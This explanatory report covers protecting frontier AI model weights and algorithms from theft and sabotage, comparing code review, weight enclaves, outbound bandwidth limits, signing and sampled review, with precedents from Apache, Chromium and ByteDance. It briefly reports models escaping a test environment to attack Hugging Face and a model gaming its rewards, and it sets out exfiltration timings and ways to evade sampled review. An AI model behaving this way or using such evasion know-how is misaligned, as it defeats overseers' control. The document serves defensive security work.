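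The office of US congressman Casar has also questioned, in a letter, whether Anthropic would notice a failure. It pointed out that a security incident in April 2026 had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic publicly attributes the incident to a misconfigured environment run by an outside evaluator and says its internal security was not a factor. The case is therefore poor evidence about Anthropic's own clusters, but it does suggest caution about letting experiments run freely and using the logs to catch problems afterwards.

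### OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened the security of its research clusters at short notice after its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This was the nearest thing to a natural experiment, in which outside events change the rules and allow a comparison of before and after. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026.

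OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. It began requiring stronger isolation for model-written code and other untrusted code. OpenAI also redesigned its network controls so that an attacker who compromised one workload could not use it to reach the internet or other internal networks.

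The strictest rules applied to cyber-related work and to Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still paused because engineers had not yet moved them to environments that met the new standard. Engineers moved safety and alignment work first.

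Separately, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published the post.

The only figure for a control's continuing overhead is OpenAI's estimate for its new monitoring system. The system checks models' activity as they run and uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing for inference would have to cut the monitored work by a sixth to make room for it. A 12-minute wait for approval before every one-hour run would reduce a researcher's output by the same proportion, though it would use her time instead of computing. The loss from monitoring a whole training run would be less than a sixth, since training also uses computing to update the weights.

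Most of the other delays came from rebuilding environments, and should shrink once engineers have moved the workloads. Review, however, adds a delay to every change. A laboratory that isolated its experiments well might slow down considerably for a few months and then work at nearly its old speed, apart from the monitoring, while one that required approval for each run would continue to face delays.

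OpenAI's experience gives little evidence of how much human code review would slow research. The company did not report that it had started requiring a colleague to approve each experimental script. Staff did carry out a form of review when they decided which workloads could resume, but they did this once per workload, not once per version. The new rules were also meant mainly to guard against what AI models might do, whereas a rule requiring code review guards mainly against people.

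The episode is hard to interpret even as a measure of isolation and monitoring, because OpenAI changed several things at once and held back its largest run partly to gather more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. It did not publish how many experiments were delayed or how long the typical delay was. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million, but these covered the computing used to investigate the attack, not lost research.

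The delay probably affected a few projects heavily, since OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter still reached a record in August. A company-wide average would not have shown how much the delay held back the people who needed Astra.

### Anthropic's lost research time

Anthropic has also disclosed several interruptions to its work in 2026, mostly in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). During some of these interruptions, researchers had to wait for case-by-case review.

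| Laboratory and date | Work stopped or slowed | Duration | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to environments used in production reinforcement learning | About a month | Each repaired environment had to be certified again |
| Anthropic, from April | Most new product features; some researchers left model training for security and safeguards | Until early summer for most teams | None reported |
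| Anthropic, after the July disclosures | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Some waited for manual review |
| OpenAI, from July | Frontier models that executed code or used internet tools in research clusters | Varied by workload | One decision per workload |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | None reported |

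Of these controls, Anthropic's April freeze on changes to its reinforcement learning environments is the closest to a rule requiring code review. Each environment consists of a task and the code that scores a model's attempts at it. Staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and reviewers began to fall behind as faulty environments accumulated. Anthropic then stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system and its review process.

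During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer than necessary. The queueing calculations predict this overload, but they don't account for wrong decisions, which the reviewers made as well as late ones.

Anthropic was looking for flaws that would teach its models to cheat, not for attempts to steal weights. A reviewer can find such flaws by checking whether the scoring works, but an attempted theft is harder to spot because the thief would try to make the code look normal. The freeze is therefore better evidence of how burdensome review is than of how much it improves security.

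It also suggests that review can save time, which estimates of delay usually ignore. In February Anthropic had discarded three days of training on one model because the model had learned to game its rewards. A review that caught the faulty environment beforehand could have saved those three days. For a long and expensive run, careful review may speed up research overall. This argument is much weaker for a one-hour experiment, where the researcher can find a mistake by running the script and checking the result.

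The security drive that also began in April had a broader effect. Anthropic gave it priority over other work, including research where necessary, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and blocked outbound traffic from its clusters by default. Anthropic did not say how many researchers it reassigned or how far their projects fell behind.

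In an update dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic said it had built prototype environments with extreme security practices and was running workloads in them to find out how much productivity it would lose. It had not added physical security to match, and it published no results.

In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, and it postponed the prototype from May to September so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. By October it planned to put inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. It announced no similar plan for research, where the code changes much more often.

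## Separating research clusters from clusters that hold the weights

A laboratory can require reviewed code on the machines that hold protected weights and let researchers run unreviewed code on the rest. Google's policies similarly become stricter depending on what data a job can reach. The SL5 draft goes further by putting the protected weights on separate machines and physically limiting what can leave them.

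### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the laboratory's whole development network has no connection to the outside world. It can span several sites joined by encrypted links, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. The network includes weight enclaves, each located in a single facility and containing protected models and the systems that read their weights directly. The rest of the network holds lower-risk models and the confined machines where unreviewed experiments run.

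A researcher testing an idea on a small model could write a script and run it immediately on a confined machine. To try the idea on the protected model, she would need a tested and signed version of the script, or the enclave would reject it. Her results would come back over a link whose maximum speed is set by hardware. Google's admission check controls which jobs may start and get credentials, but it does not limit how much data an approved job can send out. The draft's speed limit applies to every job, so it still slows a theft if a reviewer has missed a malicious line.

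The isolation causes delays unrelated to code review. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other, so anything too large for the outbound link must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that sites could exchange training updates once a day by carrying storage devices between them. Data from outside the network must also wait in a staging area until automated screening clears it. Someone preparing training data might therefore have to wait for it even though her code would need no approval.

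### Which research needs the weights

The draft places training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability of protected models inside the enclaves. Not everyone who uses a protected model has to run code there, since someone who scores its answers needs only the text.

| Research | What it needs from the protected model | Where the researcher's code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training small models from scratch | Nothing | Outside the enclave |
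| Preparing training data | Nothing, or labels in text form | Outside |
| Evaluating answers | Generated text | Outside, through an interface |
| Fine-tuning with a standard recipe | A modified copy, which stays inside | Outside; she sends data and settings to a reviewed program |
| Interpretability with standard measurements | Summaries of internal activity | Outside; she sends requests to a reviewed program |
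| Fine-tuning with a new method | Permission to read and change weights | Inside |
| Interpretability with new measurements | Full internal activity | Inside |
| Training the next frontier model | Permission to read and change weights | Inside |

Separating the clusters removes the need for prior approval for people who train small models, prepare data or evaluate answers. Someone developing a new fine-tuning method on the protected model still needs approval for each run, so the researcher with six runs in a day would still need six approvals if she were doing that work.

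Inside the enclave, the conflict is greatest for short experiments that use new code each time. Interpretability research probably has the most of these, because researchers often look at one part of a model to decide where to look next. The draft's ban on notebooks in the enclave would make this work especially difficult. Much of this research is meant to make models safer, so a laboratory may be reluctant to slow it down.

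### What a narrow interface could offer

An interface can move some of this work out of the enclave. Its simplest operation is sampling, in which a researcher sends prompts and receives text. Her scoring code stays outside, and she can change it as often as she likes.

To fine-tune a model, she could send training examples and choose settings within approved ranges. A reviewed program in the enclave would train a copy of the model, keep the copy there, and return samples and scores. This resembles the approved templates described earlier, except that she never needs permission to read the weights.

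Internal measurements are harder to offer because they are large. Take a hypothetical model with 100 layers, each of which produces 10,000 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, a record of its activity takes 2 MB per token, or 2 GB for a text of 1,000 tokens. Sending that over a 100 kB/s link would take five and a half hours. If the interface averaged the numbers over the text first, the result would be 2 MB and take 20 seconds to send. Averages could be enough for a researcher who wants to know which layers respond to a topic, but a researcher who wants to know what happened at a particular word would also need to be able to request the numbers for a single token.

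A security engineer needs to consider how someone could abuse each operation, and a researcher needs to judge whether it measures the right thing. The hardware speed limit makes the security engineer's job easier because it caps any leak at what the link can carry. Without it, the engineer would have to prove that no series of calls can leak the weights, which RAND's examples showed is hard. The limit is also simple to inspect. Rinberg argued in an online discussion that it should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or could be "literally just the width of a wire".

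The upload limit does not protect against sabotage, such as a small file of poisoned training examples, so fine-tuning operations need stricter review than sampling. It also does little against an intruder who uses the model without removing it. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024), an early and detailed case for the idea, acknowledges that someone who hacked the data centre could run the model without monitoring, but considers this less damaging than theft.

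When the interface lacks an operation, the researcher can ask for a new one or submit her script for review and run it in the enclave. A new operation is worthwhile if many people will use it. If it takes 20 hours to write and approve, that works out to six minutes per run over 200 runs, but 20 hours if she uses it once. A more flexible interface would reduce the number of requests, but an interface that accepts arbitrary formulas is close to one that accepts arbitrary code.

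*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) tested how little data a strong model could send out and still be useful. Haiku, a small Claude model, drafted an answer to a problem and wrote ten yes/no questions about its draft. The much stronger Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its draft. The side with the strong model can run its own copy of Haiku to reproduce the questions, so only Opus's answers, ten bits in total, have to cross the boundary.

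The gains from Opus's answers were small. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, Haiku corrected 7.9 per cent of the problems that Opus could solve but Haiku could not. Haiku still corrected 6.5 per cent when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from checking its work. On a set of programming problems, the figures were 37.9 and 36.4 per cent. Opus also had the correct solutions when it replied, which would not be possible with an open research problem. A laboratory could use such an interface to get some help from a model it considered very dangerous, but could learn little about the model itself.

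### How long a theft would take

An outbound limit works because weights are much larger than text. One terabyte takes 11.6 days to transfer at 1 MB/s and 116 days at 100 kB/s. But a thief can compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) estimates that weights can shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 if the thief is willing to use a lot of computing power to restore them.

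| Outbound limit | Daily allowance | 1 TB as it is | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 86 GB | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 kB/s | 8.6 GB | 116 days | 7.2 days | 28 hours |
| 10 kB/s | 864 MB | 3.2 years | 72 days | 11.6 days |
| 1 kB/s | 86 MB | 32 years | 2 years | 116 days |

These times assume that the thief can use the link's full capacity. If he can use only a tenth of it, they are ten times longer. They also grow in proportion to model size, and some frontier models now take up several terabytes.

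Ordinary evaluation can run under a fairly tight bandwidth limit. Suppose 500 researchers each run six evaluations a day, and each evaluation collects 1,000 answers of 500 tokens. At about four bytes per token, the answers come to 6 GB a day, or 69 kB/s if spread evenly. A 100 kB/s link could carry that, though results would queue at busy times.

Reasoning text is a bigger problem. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the total rises to 126 GB a day, more than even a 1 MB/s link can carry. AI agents that work outside the enclave but get their instructions from a protected model inside would also use up the allowance quickly, because each needs a steady stream of text. At 50 tokens a second each, 500 agents would fill a 100 kB/s link.

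Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. The enclave could strip out the model's reasoning, combine results or extract only what the researcher needs. The protected model could also write a high-level plan for an experiment and leave less capable models outside to carry it out. Redwood Research similarly notes that if a program generates many answers and keeps only the best, the others never have to leave.

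But most of these bandwidth savings require more code inside the enclave. A researcher who studies how a model reasons cannot do her work if the reasoning is stripped out. A program in the enclave could read the reasoning and return scores, which would use almost no bandwidth, but the program would need review each time she changed it. A laboratory that sets a very low bandwidth limit may therefore make evaluation code subject to review again.

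Compression avoids this problem, since one reviewed program can compress everyone's text. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to predict the text and transmitted only what the model got wrong. With small add-ons trained for different subjects, this reduced chat text to about a tenth of the size of its token codes, which take roughly two bytes per token. At that rate, the 6 GB of daily answers would shrink to about 300 MB, or 3.5 kB/s. In a separate test, asking the model to rewrite its answers briefly roughly halved the size again, but this changes the wording, which is a problem for an evaluator studying how the model expresses itself.

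Rinberg and colleagues argue that compression favours the defender because weights are generally harder to compress than text. This example makes that less certain, because compression reduces the text about 20 times, close to the bottom of the range estimated for weights. A laboratory could lower its limit from 100 kB/s to 10 kB/s and still have room for the compressed answers, but a thief who could compress the weights 100 times would need less than two weeks to steal them. A limit of 1 kB/s would restore the 116 days but would be too slow even for the compressed answers.

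How long a theft of the weights needs to take depends on how quickly staff can detect and stop it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that last days or weeks and give staff a chance to intervene, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. A limit of 100 kB/s would put a theft of compressed weights in the middle category, so the laboratory would also need monitoring that reliably alerted staff within about a day.

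The SL5 draft doesn't set a numerical limit. It recommends choosing one based on the model's size and the expected attackers, and lists the specific thresholds as an open question. It also assumes that protected models are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where they are not. This assumption looks reasonable for text that researchers read, doubtful for the output of large numbers of agents, and wrong for raw internal activity.

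RAND's output-limited environment would be much stricter. Its suggested cap of 1 per cent a year is 10 GB for a one-terabyte model, and the 500 researchers' answers would use that up in less than two days. But people working inside the environment can read results there without sending them out. Redwood Research proposed a compromise in which approved researchers work in an intermediate data centre next to the one that holds the weights. Limits apply between the two centres and again between the intermediate centre and the outside world. The wider SL5 network plays a similar role, since a thief who got the weights out of an enclave would still have to get them out of an isolated network.

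### Why a public service is harder to limit

Research is much easier to protect this way than a service with millions of users. The LessWrong post *text compression can be used to help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte. A thief who controlled all that traffic could take the model in a day. One commenter put both figures at 1 to 10 TB, which leaves the ratio roughly unchanged.

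Redwood Research had expected a better ratio. It reasoned that a company would not generate far more text with its best model than it had used in training, because beyond that point the money would be better spent on training a stronger model. The number of tokens generated over the model's lifetime might therefore be close to its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The later estimate covers all of OpenAI's models, including cheap ones that produce a lot of text, so it does not show whether this holds for the strongest model alone. Redwood Research gave its proposal about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could steal the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance that compressing output and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence.

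For heavy traffic, the 2025 paper by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposes checking whether the text is genuine, because a thief who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in the model's word choices. A separate trusted server recalculates each response with the same random seed and flags words the model would have been unlikely to produce. The method was tested on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and on the largest it left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic usable for theft. Stealing a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

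The method could also protect the samples that researchers collect, because the trusted server can repeat the calculation. It would not directly cover the output of a new measurement script. The trusted server would have to run that script too, and someone would first have to decide whether its intended output was safe.

### Objections to separate clusters

Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. The researcher's mistake with filler symbols would show up at any size, because it was in her script, but the benefit of her penalty term might not. Starting with small models could still save her time. With one-hour runs and a four-hour wait for approval, five runs outside the enclave and one inside take 10 hours, compared with 30 hours for six inside. If the last run doesn't confirm the earlier ones and she has to repeat all six inside, she still saves time on average as long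 as small-model results carry over more than one time in three. A laboratory could measure this by recording how often runs in the enclave confirm earlier runs outside. Starting with small models doesn't help researchers who study behaviour that only large models have.

Shared storage could undo the separation, because a job in the enclave could avoid the outbound limit by writing the weights to a folder open to both clusters. With shared code libraries, an insider could add a malicious line to an unreviewed library and wait for an enclave job to load it. The enclave therefore needs its own storage and its own copies of libraries, which admission control checks against signed fingerprints. Redwood Research suggests cables that can physically carry data in only one direction, which would suit the route into the enclave. Researchers would have to use older software, since each new version of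 a library would need review before the enclave could use it.

The laboratory would also have to find all the existing copies of its weights, since an enclave is of little use while copies remain elsewhere. Thiergart (2025) said in a May talk, *Security*, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops.

More projects may need the enclave over time. As the strongest model improves, researchers will want it to generate training data, grade answers and write code, and each new protected model adds to the work inside. Many of these uses need only text, so an interface could handle them within its bandwidth. The laboratory could also take older models off the protected list once they pose less risk. But if it considers every model above a certain size extremely dangerous, the separation may bring little benefit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues acknowledge this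 limitation in their own layered design.

The most serious weakness of this design is that it exposes algorithmic secrets. Researchers develop new training methods largely through small experiments, which this design leaves in the less protected zone. As Thiergart pointed out, these secrets can be just a couple of lines of code, so an outbound limit cannot protect them. A 10 kB file would cross a 100 kB/s link in a tenth of a second. The secrets are also valuable. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

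The SL5 draft does protect them to some extent. It counts AI research and software among the critical assets, and the wider network where researchers work has no outside connection. A laboratory that separates its clusters without isolating the whole network would lack this protection. RAND considers it reasonable for a laboratory to aim for a high security level for its weights and a lower one for its methods if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

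Requiring review for every experiment would not stop methods from leaking either, because a researcher can remember a method and describe it to someone else. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person knows only part of the work. Thiergart warned that the extreme form common in US government programmes would reduce productivity too much at AI companies. RAND also expects the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for methods than for weights, since the restrictions have to cover conversations and travel as well as computers.

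### Prototypes so far

Parts of the design are already in use or being tested. Anthropic's security measures of May 2025 included preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth, and the company has since built its prototype high-security environments. In their tests, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues measured how much a thief could hide in a model's responses, but not how the checks would affect researchers' work.

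Whether inference could continue at all under SL5 was still on Thiergart's list of open problems in 2025. The draft that she and her colleagues published ten months later allows inference inside the enclaves but leaves open whether some chip-level controls are feasible for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the group behind the draft, lists prototyping solutions to such gaps as one of the steps.

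A 2026 report from the US think tank IFP recommends that the government use one of its own facilities to prototype guidelines for protecting weights. A government site would be a good place to test whether the boundary withstands a capable attacker. To find out how often researchers need something the interface lacks, a laboratory would have to move a real project into an enclave for several months and count the requests.

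## Reviewing experimental code before it runs or afterwards

Code that runs outside a weight enclave can start without a reviewer's approval, but a laboratory may still want to know exactly what ran and have someone read part of it later. Fast-path signing, which automatically signs unreviewed code for restricted environments, creates a record of what ran, and post-hoc review depends on that record.

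### Fast-path signing step by step

Suppose the researcher who does six runs in a day is testing her penalty term on a small model. When she launches a run, a tool saves a snapshot of her files and settings, even if she hasn't committed them. A build service that she cannot alter turns the snapshot into a program and records its provenance, which at Google includes the outside packages and the full build parameters.

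The service signs the program with a key reserved for unreviewed code. The signature makes the program traceable, and the separate key prevents other systems from treating the program as reviewed code.

Admission control checks the signature and gives the job a restricted identity. The job might be able to read public data and small models and write to the researcher's folder, but it could not open the protected weights, reach the internet or interfere with a colleague's jobs. These limits provide most of the protection, because a signed malicious program can still do anything its identity permits.

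Someone could grant that identity access to the weights by mistake. Service owners at Google can restrict the data itself so that only jobs meeting particular code requirements can read it. A weight store with the same restriction would block any program signed with the key for unreviewed code, whatever its permissions.

The signature expires after, say, a week, and launching the program again requires a new build. This prevents a quick experiment from becoming a tool that colleagues rely on for months without anyone having reviewed it. It also prevents an insider from stockpiling signed programs for later use. Expiry should block only new launches, so that it doesn't cut off a three-week training run partway through.

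If the penalty term works, the researcher will want to try it on the protected model. She submits the same program under an identity that can read that model's weights. This identity requires reviewed code, so admission control rejects the program and forwards its source to a reviewer. Once he approves it, the build service signs the program with the key for reviewed code. She needs approval only for this run, not for her six runs on the small model.

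The reviewer must also consider the files the script loads. These may include a settings file or a saved model from an unreviewed run, and some common formats for saved models can execute code when opened. The stricter environment should accept only formats that cannot do this.

Google's loosest working policy, which requires only that code be traceable, already covers the first half of this process for services without sensitive data. The expiry date and automatic referral to a reviewer would be additions.

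### What a later review can still repair

A colleague is about equally likely to notice a problem in experimental code whether he reviews it before or after the run, but the timing determines what he can do about the problem.

| Harm | If a reviewer notices it before the run | If a reviewer notices it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bug that spoils a run | The researcher fixes it first | She loses one run, and has often found the bug herself |
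| Deleted or overwritten files | The files survive | Staff restore them, if the job could not reach the backup |
| Interference with colleagues' runs | The runs continue | Colleagues repeat the runs but lose the time |
| Backdoor or poisoned training data | The model stays clean | Staff retrain from a clean version, if they find it before release |
| Leaked training method | The method stays secret | Nobody can recall it |
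| Copied weights | The weights stay inside | Nobody can recall them |

For ordinary bugs, requiring approval before a run usually takes more time than it saves. If the researcher waited half an hour for review before each 75-minute cycle, the reviewer would have to catch a fatal mistake in at least 40 per cent of her runs to make up for the delay.

Labs can repair sabotage up to a point. Provenance records let investigators find every model that a malicious script touched, but the damage depends on how long the script went unnoticed. If investigators find a backdoor after two days, the lab loses two days of training, but if they find it after release, customers have already used the model.

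A review after code runs can identify who stole model weights and perhaps prevent another theft, but the thief still has the copy. Fast-path signing is therefore suitable only for jobs that cannot access the weights. Like separate clusters, it leaves training methods exposed.

A reviewer who reads code after it runs can see the logs, output and network traffic as well as the script, and can read all six of the day's versions in one sitting instead of being interrupted six times. But nobody is waiting for the review, so it is easy to put off. If teams review each other's runs, a laboratory could suspend fast-path signing for any team that falls more than two days behind on its reviews.

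### The arithmetic of reviewing a sample

A laboratory can also review only a random sample of runs. Let p be the share of runs that someone reviews and q the probability that a reviewer recognises a bad run when he reads it. The chance of catching any one bad run is pq, so all n bad runs escape with probability (1 − pq)^n. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − pq)^n

| Bad runs | 10% reviewed (p = 0.1, q = 0.5) | 50% reviewed (p = 0.5, q = 0.5) | All reviewed (p = 1, q = 0.5) |
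|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 76% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 60 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If a laboratory reviews a tenth of its runs, a thief who needs only one run has a 95 per cent chance of escaping notice. If it reviews every run, the chance is still 50 per cent. A saboteur who needs twenty runs will probably be caught.

The difference is larger when measured by the penalty needed to deter theft and sabotage. Suppose an insider can gain G and would lose L if caught, and each act has a 5% chance of being caught. If he gains it all from one theft, his expected loss is 0.05L, so L must exceed 20G to deter him. If the same gain takes 20 acts of sabotage, each act brings him G/20 for the same expected loss, so L only has to exceed G. Catching one act also exposes the others, because investigators can read the stored code for all his earlier runs.

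This calculation assumes an insider who fears punishment. An outsider using a stolen account has little to lose when the laboratory identifies the account's owner, and an employee who plans to flee the country may not care either.

The formula also holds only if each review is an independent chance to notice the problem. Suppose instead that reviewers always recognise half of all malicious tricks and never recognise the other half. The average q is still 0.5, but a saboteur who keeps using one trick has a 44 per cent chance of being caught over 20 runs, rather than 64 per cent, and the chance never rises above 50 per cent however long he continues.

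Limits on outgoing data can force a thief to behave more like a saboteur. One terabyte of weights compressed 16 times is 62.5 GB. If a laboratory let people run unread code beside the weights but capped output at 1 GB per run, a thief would need 63 runs to copy the whole file. At the 10 per cent sampling rate, he would have about an even chance of being caught within 14 runs, when he would have less than a quarter of the file. By the last run, the chance would be 96 per cent. This works only if reviewers read the sampled scripts promptly, because a thief who could launch all 63 runs in one afternoon would finish before anyone looked.

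For a laboratory with 3,000 runs a day, reviewing a tenth of them afterwards at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Seven full-time reviewers could do that and would be busy 89 per cent of the time. A load that high can create long waits for researchers if runs need prior approval, but when review happens afterwards, a backlog only delays the detection of problems.

Automated checks could direct reviewers to riskier runs. Suppose the checks flag 300 of the 3,000 runs, and reviewers read 240 of those and 60 of the remaining 2,700. Each flagged bad run then has a 40 per cent chance of being caught. But an insider who knows how to avoid the flags would have only a 20 per cent chance of being caught over 20 runs, compared with 64 per cent under a plain random sample. A laboratory that targets its reviews should therefore still select a substantial share of them at random.

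### Reviewing after the commit at Apache

Several open-source projects have reviewed some changes before committing them and others afterwards. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) call the first practice "review-then-commit" and the second "commit-then-review" in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, a study of the mailing lists and code archives of six projects, including the Apache web server, the Subversion version-control system and the FreeBSD operating system. The study extends *Open source software peer review practices* (Rigby, German and Storey, 2008), which covered only Apache.

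The slide *Commit-then-Review 1998* lists Apache's reasons for letting developers commit code before review. Developers' time was fragmented, and reviews did not happen when people were working. A researcher waiting for approval between runs would have a similar problem.

Apache let only trusted developers commit before review, and it expected its core developers to read every commit. Any core developer could veto a change and have it removed. Nine of the projects whose policies Rigby and colleagues list allowed commit-then-review, and all nine also used review-then-commit.

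Depending on the project, the median time from a commit to its first comment was 1.9 to 4.0 hours, and three-quarters of first comments arrived within 9.4 to 12.8 hours. This is fast enough to stop a bad change from spreading through a codebase, but a one-hour job that copied weights would finish before the typical first comment.

All four projects with usable data on both orders completed reviews faster when the commit came first, but reviewers raised fewer issues, which in this study also include questions and false alarms. At Apache, reviews took 37 per cent less time and reviewers raised about a quarter fewer issues, after adjustment for the size of the change, the experience of the people involved and the number of reviewers. Reviewers may have read committed code less carefully, or they may have skipped minor objections to code already in use, but the archives don't show which.

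It is equally hard to tell how many commits anyone read. Only 8 per cent of Apache's commits received a reply. Developers by custom commented only when they had something new to add, so silence could mean that several people had read a change and found nothing wrong, or that nobody had opened it. One Apache developer feared the practice would become "commit-then-whatever". Rigby and colleagues found that the number of reviews rose and fell with the number of commits at Apache, Subversion and FreeBSD, which is some evidence against this. They also report that only 2 to 3 per cent of issues were found after a week, but this is reassuring only if people kept looking, because the figure leaves out flaws that nobody found.

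At Apache, a small group of the most active reviewers took part in 72 per cent of the reviews of committed code. A laboratory that relied on volunteers would probably depend on a few people too, which is a reason to assign sampled runs to named reviewers.

Apache and Subversion also used a compromise. A core developer posted a change and asked for comments by a deadline, and if nobody replied, the project treated the change as approved. With a 15-minute deadline, the researcher would wait at most 90 minutes over six runs, but a thief's change would be approved whenever his colleagues were too busy to object.

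These projects provide better evidence about mistakes than about theft. Their reviewers looked mainly for defects. Most Apache users also receive new code only in a later release, which leaves time to remove a bad commit, whereas a research script can do damage within minutes of launch.

### Chromium's withdrawal of "to be reviewed"

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, once allowed some changes to enter its codebase before review. The author marked the change "TBR", for "to be reviewed", and named a reviewer. Chromium's *Code Reviews* still required that person to review the change later and the author to address any comments in a follow-up. Developers were to use TBR rarely, mostly to undo a change that had broken the build, update documentation or make mechanical edits across many directories. Urgency or a slow reviewer was not a sufficient reason to use it.

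The system was less orderly in practice. In *RFC*, a 2018 discussion he started, Gable acknowledged that the text after "TBR=" did not have to match a real reviewer. He wanted to simplify the system, partly to make TBR changes easier to audit. One frequent user of TBR had not realised that the tools recorded him as approving his own changes. Others reported that people often confused the buttons for approving and testing a change, so an author could approve his own code by accident.

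Chromium withdrew the option in two stages. According to an earlier version of the notice, *Mandatory Code-Review and OWNERS*, an audit service would start filing a bug report in late 2020 for each change approved only by its author. The ban took effect on 24 March 2021, according to Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS*. Until then, a check in the developers' own tools enforced the rules, but committers could bypass it. The review server now blocks changes approved only by their author.

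Chromium's stated reason was the integrity of Chrome's source code and the software built from it. The decision shows that the project's leaders no longer considered review after the commit sufficient for code that goes into a browser. Chromium did not cite an attack or publish a count of TBR changes that nobody had ever read, so the decision does not show how well that review had worked.

Chromium replaced TBR with narrow exceptions that software can check. A bot called Rubber Stamper approves clean reversals of earlier changes, edits to certain harmless file types, and changes less than 14 days old that are copied exactly to other branches. Large mechanical changes can skip approval by the owners of each directory, but a second person still has to approve them. Documentation now needs review as well. Senior leaders were divided on this, but the majority decided that better documentation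 was worth the loss of productivity.

Even these exceptions needed tightening. The bot cannot give an owner's approval, because anyone able to create a reversal could then silently undo a security fix. During development it had a related power, which an engineer removed in December 2020 in a change titled *Remove Owners-Override label due to security hole*. In January 2022, after reports of problematic changes entering without review, Clinton (2022) announced in *PSA* that an approval would no longer carry over to a new version that added or removed files. Otherwise, someone could get approval for a harmless change and then add a different file. A fast-path system would need similar care, since an attacker could exploit an automatic exemption that grants slightly too much.

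Chromium's new rules resemble the approved templates for runs that differ only in their settings, since both let a machine approve changes it can verify as harmless. New experimental code would not qualify for this automatic approval. But Chromium's ban on unreviewed changes covers only what enters the shared codebase, and a developer can still run an unreviewed change on her own computer. The ban is therefore a precedent for requiring review when a researcher merges her code or moves it to a stricter environment, but it is of little help in deciding whether she should need approval to experiment.

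### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The intern worked in its advertising technology team. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its online services or other commercial projects. It also said that a claim that the incident had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars was exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024).

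The company then sued him in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, plus expenses and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company accused the intern, Tian Keyu, of tampering with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* cites an internal memo accusing him of sabotaging his team's training tasks through "code manipulation and unauthorized modifications".

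The court found Tian in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the damages claimed, and to forfeit all his wages. *挑战李飞飞*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports this outcome, citing an October 2026 Bloomberg interview with Tian. In its account, Tian admitted that he had acted wrongly and said he had shut down a program another intern was running to free computing power for other researchers. am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, also a second-hand account of the interview, says instead that he wanted the computing power for himself and that he interfered by contaminating other people's training.

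In its reported statements, ByteDance does not explain how it discovered the interference, how many runs were affected or whether anyone had reviewed his code. The two months in its claim are the only public indication of how long the tampering lasted.

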